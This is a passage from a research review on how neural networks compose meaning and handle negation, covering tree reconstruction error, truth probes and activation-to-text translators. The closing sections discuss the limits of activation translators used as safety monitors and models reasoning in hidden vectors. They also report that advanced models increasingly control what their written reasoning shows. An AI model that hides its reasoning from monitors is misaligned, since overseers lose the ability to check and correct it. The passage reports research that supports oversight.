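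Reversing all the signs gives a working "not" in this code. But "not red or not square" comes out as (−1, −1, −0.75), which accepts only objects that are neither red nor square, when it should also accept a red circle. Linear operators can therefore do well on simple phrases and still fail on nested ones. The same problem arises in any code where "not" exactly reverses the signs and "or" is linear. "Not (not red or not square)" should mean "red and square", but the signs cancel and leave the vector for "red or square". The mirroring that Andreas and Klein saw was only approximate, so their network may not have this problem, but good scores on single operations can't rule it out.

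### Missing controls and later tests

The experiment covered one small game and had no control for structure that might exist without training. Negating a description swaps the targets and non-targets in the encoder's input, and even an untrained encoder might turn that regular change into a regular change in its output vector. One could test this by freezing a random encoder, training only the decoder, and fitting N again.

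Fitting N to scrambled pairs would also help, because a 64-by-64 matrix can send any 64 linearly independent vectors to any chosen targets and so could memorize many pairs. Andreas and Klein tested N on new messages but did not report whether the meanings of those messages were also new. If "red" and "not red" appeared in both the training and test sets, N may partly have learned where those particular meanings lie.

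Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, came closest to providing this test. Their speaker described a set of objects with up to five symbols rather than a vector. Mu and Goodman trained small models to turn the messages for, say, "green" and "triangle" into a message for "green and triangle", and held out 20% of the "and" and "or" combinations. When speaker and listener saw different examples, listeners were 70% accurate with the constructed messages for held-out combinations, compared with 84% with the speaker's own messages and 56% with messages for the most similar other concept.

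The operators carried over imperfectly to new combinations. They were also hard to interpret. For example, one speaker's usual message for "green and triangle" contained symbols from its message for "green" but none from its message for "triangle". Mu and Goodman also left nested concepts to future work.

A similar test on vectors failed in *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals* (Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2020). The speaker in the game had to indicate an object, such as the biggest or the darkest. The researchers tried to construct the message for "biggest" as "darkest" minus "lightest" plus "smallest". In one setting with ten objects, listeners chose correctly 64% of the time with real messages but 8% with constructed ones, which is no better than guessing. They reached 14% when a trained network combined the messages.

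This counts against expecting compositional vectors in every game, but the conditions were unfavourable. Lan and colleagues used messages of only two numbers, and the speaker received its ten possible instructions as ten unrelated labels, so nothing in the input connected "biggest" with "smallest".

### Tree reconstruction error

The method of 2017 depends on finding messages related by a particular operation. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, introduced a more general score, tree reconstruction error or TRE. It requires the structure of each input to be known, such as ⟨red, square⟩, and a rule * for combining vectors, such as addition. The procedure then searches for the vectors for "red", "square" and the other parts that best reproduce the network's real representations:

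f̂(part) = η_part

f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′)

TRE = (1/n) Σ δ( f(x_i), f̂(d_i) )

Here f(x_i) is the network's representation of input x_i, d_i is the structure of that input, η_part is the fitted vector for a part, and δ measures distance. A score of zero means the parts reproduce every representation exactly.

Suppose a network represents a red square as 3, a red circle as 5, a blue square as 7 and a blue circle as 9. If red is 0, blue is 4, square is 3 and circle is 5, adding these values gives all four numbers exactly, so TRE is 0. If the blue circle were 13, no set of values would reproduce all four numbers, and the smallest possible average error would be 1.

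Andreas found that in a network learning to classify coloured digits, TRE first rose and then fell during training, along with the amount of information the representations carried about the input. Two-word English phrases with higher TRE tended to get lower human ratings of compositionality, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Polo shirt" was among the phrases with the lowest TRE and "nest egg" among those with the highest. Andreas also proved that, given some conditions on the distance measure, inputs with similar structures must have similar representations when TRE is small, though the converse need not hold.

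The last experiment trained 100 speaker–listener pairs. Pairs with more compositional codes had a smaller gap between their scores on familiar and new objects, but they also tended to score worse overall. Many had low TRE for a trivial reason, such as the speaker always sending the same message. Some pairs generalized well with codes that were not very compositional.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, used other measures and also found little relation between how compositional a code was and how well it generalized. At least one of their three compositionality scores correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. However, new listeners learned compositional codes more easily.

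Andreas also held that researchers have to restrict the combining rule * in advance. If every input has a different structure, some rule always gives a TRE of zero, because it can list the correct output for each pair of parts. The linear form of N and M provided such a restriction in 2017, although a large matrix still leaves some room for memorization.

Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, showed the danger using codes they had written themselves. TRE was low even for random codes when the combining rule was a small neural network, but it separated random codes from compositional ones when the rule was linear.

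Korbak and colleagues mainly criticized measures other than TRE, most of which assume that a message's meaning is the overlap of its parts' meanings, as in "blue circle". Negation doesn't work that way, because no set of objects corresponds to "not" on its own. Of the seven measures they tested, only TRE gave high scores to all six of their more complex compositional codes. A low score on another measure may therefore mean only that a code combines its parts in a more complex way.

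As one safeguard, *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) compares the score with what meaningless labels would produce, dividing the TRE for real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones.

A related measure has a trivial solution. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, train an operator to predict the vector for a phrase like "jump twice" from the vectors for "jump" and "twice". They report that the operator's error predicts how well small transformers handle unfamiliar commands when the training data contain noise words. But they define the phrase's vector as the average of the two word vectors. The operator can compute that average whatever the network has learned, so a low error is not evidence of compositional structure.

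## 2021 to 2026: composition and translation in language models

After 2020, researchers asked many of the same questions about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text rather than from a small game or a set of pictures. Some of this work builds directly on Andreas and Klein's, while other studies share only the idea.

### Programs in place of layouts

In *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation*, Subramanian, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) built CodeVQA, a system in which a language model writes the plan for answering a question as computer code. Klein was a co-author, and Subramanian had led the 2020 study of module faithfulness. The researchers cite the 2016 dynamic module network as a forerunner, but note that adding or removing a module in such a network means changing the parser, and replacing one means retraining.

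CodeVQA gives the question to Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, which returns a short Python program without seeing the image. The program can call three functions:

- `query(image, question)` writes captions for the parts of the image most relevant to the question, and a language model then answers from the captions.
- `get_pos(image, text)` returns the coordinates of the point that best matches a phrase such as "horse".
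- `find_matching_image(images, text)` picks the image that best fits a description.

Ordinary Python code handles the remaining steps. One question about a set of photographs was whether the train next to a platform and the train near the snow were the same colour. The program found the photograph that fit each description, ran the query "What color is the train?" on each, and compared the answers. It correctly answered no. A system that put all the captions into a single prompt answered yes, although the captions contained the information it needed.

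The system uses its modules without training them for the task. The researchers wrote programs for 50 sample questions from each dataset, and the system gives Codex the examples whose questions are most similar to the new one.

| System | GQA (single images) | COVR (sets of images) | NLVR2 (pairs of images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same models, no programs | 46.6% | 45.8% | 63.4% |
| CodeVQA | 49.0% | 50.7% | 64.0% |
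| Best listed network trained on the dataset | 65.1% | 57.9% | 83.1% |

The first two systems use the same language and vision models, so the gap between them measures what the programs add. The gain was largest, at roughly 30%, on GQA questions about left and right or top and bottom, which a program can answer by comparing coordinates. Networks trained on each dataset still scored much higher.

In 2015 the plan was often wrong, but when Subramanian and colleagues examined 100 of CodeVQA's wrong answers on COVR, they found a faulty program in only 14. Irrelevant captions contributed to 31, and mistakes in answering from the captions contributed to 25. They also argue that the modules are interpretable because they stay frozen. Freezing stops modules from dividing the work in unintended ways, as they can in joint training. But `query` accepts almost any question, so a program can pass it the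 whole problem, in which case the readable plan explains very little.

*Zero-Shot Video Question Answering with Procedural Programs* (2023) traces CodeVQA and two similar systems, VisProg and ViperGPT, back to neural module networks and extends the approach to video.

General-purpose models now accept images directly and answer questions about them without separate modules or a written program. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions from GQA and other datasets. They counted only questions that a model had originally answered correctly, so the negation should have changed the answer. On GQA, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 39% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 26%. Neither is its company's strongest model, and a model might treat an odd "not" as a typing error. Even so, a correct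 program that found the original answer and then excluded it could not repeat that answer.

### Phrases and the vectors of their parts

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas found that a linear classifier could predict the current state of an object in a text, such as whether a beaker is empty, from a language model's activations. Editing those activations predictably changed the text the model generated next.

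Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, took their definition of compositionality from Andreas's tree reconstruction error. They applied it to 823,000 phrases and four language models of the time, including BERT and GPT-2. Andreas's method searches for the best vector for each part, but Liu and Neubig used the vectors that the model itself produced for the two parts, a and b. They then fitted a rule for predicting the vector of the whole phrase:

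r(ab) ≈ α₁ r(a) + α₂ r(b) + β

For BERT, this makes the vector for "green eggs and ham" equal to 12 times the vector for "green eggs", plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus a constant. In most cases the rule did better than a small neural network given the same task. The raw similarity scores were misleadingly high because these models' vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so Liu and Neubig also measured how close each prediction came to the vector for a random phrase.

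A good measure of compositional meaning should give low scores to idioms. "Sail under false colors" has little to do with sailing, whereas "distribute among poor parishioners" means what its words suggest. Liu and Neubig collected human ratings for 1,001 idioms and matched phrases and found that the models' scores mostly did not agree with these ratings. A phrase's vector can therefore be a regular function of its parts even when the phrase is an idiom.

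Simply adding word vectors has another problem, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" come out the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a formula that keeps track of who does what:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. W and b then turn the sum of the grids into a vector of the right size. In an invented example, "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). With cats as the subject and dogs as the object, the grids add up to one with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Swapping the animals gives rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Adding the word vectors alone gives (4, 3) in both cases.

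McCoy and colleagues first decide which roles to look for and then fit the formula to a network's activations. These first two steps resemble tree reconstruction error. They then replace the real activations with the formula's output and let the network continue, to test whether it still behaves correctly. They did this with GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. With the best set of roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task.

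The formula also lets researchers edit one part of a sentence. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as the object's adjective and added it back as the subject's. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

A formula with this many adjustable numbers might memorize a separate vector for every pairing of word and role. To check, the researchers withheld some pairings while fitting it. For almost every network, the formula still predicted the withheld pairings better than memorization would allow, with an exception for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The negation matrix of 2017 lacked this kind of evidence.

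But the researchers chose the roles themselves, using a separate grammatical or logical analysis for each task, and the inputs came from narrow templates. The formula describes the vectors but not how the network computes them. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks often handle new combinations badly, and suggest that a network may develop compositional vectors only for combinations that appeared in its training. They see these networks as approximating symbol systems, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn pictured a network that implements one exactly. They cite later interpretability work by Andreas, but the formula goes back to a 1990 proposal by Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors.

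### What "not" does to an activation

The matrix that Andreas and Klein fitted for "not" roughly mirrored each message across a central point. In language models, negation looks more like a shift. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, used pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They averaged the difference between the activations over 150 pairs in each language:

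d = (1/N) Σ (h_neg − h_pos)

Adding a multiple of d while a model translated a positive sentence usually made the translation negative, and subtracting it usually removed the negation from a negative one. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, adding worked for 98% of English sentences and subtracting for 88%. The vector from English also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences, although in the weakest case it added a negation only 48% of the time. Random vectors almost never had this effect.

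Mirroring an activation twice returns it to its starting point, but adding d twice moves it further away. The shift can therefore mark a sentence as negative, but a separate mechanism must determine how two negations interact. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) proposes one for models that judge whether a claim follows from several premises. The model finds a premise about the same event as the claim and multiplies their polarities, written as +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The claim is true if the product is +1 and false if it is −1, so two negations cancel. If no premise matches, the answer is "unknown".

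The shift also leaves open how a model gets from "not a gas" to "solid". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two possibilities in *How Language Models Process Negation*. A model might suppress words related to gas, or it might construct a new representation that promotes words such as "solid". In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, they found signs of construction in more than 80% of examples and of suppression in more than 30%. Later layers often caused errors by promoting familiar associations, as in "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The model preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of negated prompts, but disabling attention in the later layers raised this to 67.8%. Zhou and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper.

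Yoon and colleagues found that suppression played a larger part. When the question was "What is not the capital of Spain?", models weakened "Madrid" and promoted a default alternative such as "Paris". If the suppression was too weak, they answered "Madrid", and this happened more often when they had been confident of the original answer. The two studies' findings may differ because of their questions, since "not an amphibian" suggests mammals and birds, while "not Madrid" suggests no particular city that a model could construct.

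### Whether a negated statement is true

To find out whether a model represents truth, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that sorts activations from true and false statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tried them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes got the negated statements almost perfectly backwards. This would happen if the probes detected only whether the city and the country belong together:

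| Statement | City and country belong together | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes |

The two columns differ only for the negated statements. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones, so by then the model had combined the fact with the negation.

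*Represented but misread* (2026) reports the same reversal in two base models, which were trained to predict text but not further trained to answer questions. The models' activations contained the correct information, since other probes could decode from them whether each negated statement was true, but the models answered "False" almost every time. Further training corrected the answers, and the probe trained on plain statements no longer reversed the negated ones.

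Whether a probe transfers to negated statements also depends on the model's ability. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes did no better than chance on any of six topics in Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on all six in the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also ran a control of the kind that the 2017 experiment lacked. Probes for truth scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, when Llama-3.1-8B had random weights, and a perfect 1.0 when it had its trained weights.

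Klein and three colleagues used negation to search for a truth signal without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimize (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term is zero when the probabilities add to one, and the second keeps the probe from choosing 0.5 for both. On average the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can score equally well on this formula. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, many probes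 learned to detect the added word instead of the reviewer's opinion. Burns and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper, though both studies rely on negation changing a network's vectors in a regular way.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only the property that a researcher trained it to detect. Translating activations into sentences is more open-ended, and has the same aim as the translator that Andreas, Dragan and Klein built in 2017. The natural language autoencoder, which Šekrst and Geld examine, checks each description by having a second copy of the model rebuild the activation from that description.

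The copy that writes the description is a language model with its own knowledge and tendencies, so it may add things that were never in the activation. For example, if an activation represents only the Eiffel Tower, the description might include a family holiday in Paris. The second copy could still rebuild the vector well, because "Paris" points towards the Eiffel Tower and the invented family would barely affect the score. Deleting one claim at a time and rebuilding the vector would expose some of these additions, but not a false claim that improves the reconstruction.

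The 2017 test compared a listener's beliefs instead of vectors. Its translator chose from a fixed list of phrases people had used in the same game, so it could pick the wrong phrase but could not make up a new detail. An autoencoder's words are not tied to human usage in this way, so if training rewards only reconstruction, the two copies may come to use words in ways that allow reconstruction but mislead a person.

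Matching beliefs requires a known set of situations, such as the possible positions of two cars, and nobody has such a set for everything a language model might represent. A partial substitute is to check whether a description helps someone predict what the model will do in new cases.

Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

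### Neuralese as unwritten reasoning

The newer meaning of "neuralese" is reasoning inside a single model rather than messages between two. Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other programs can check these steps for signs of trouble. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to reason without writing out the steps, by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word. In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues used "neuralese" for this kind of reasoning in the scenario *AI 2027*, in which future systems pass long vectors back to themselves.

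Language models compute with vectors before producing each word, so they can do some reasoning without words even if nobody designs them to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute judges that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so a reliable way to translate activations would now be much more useful than it was for two simulated cars.
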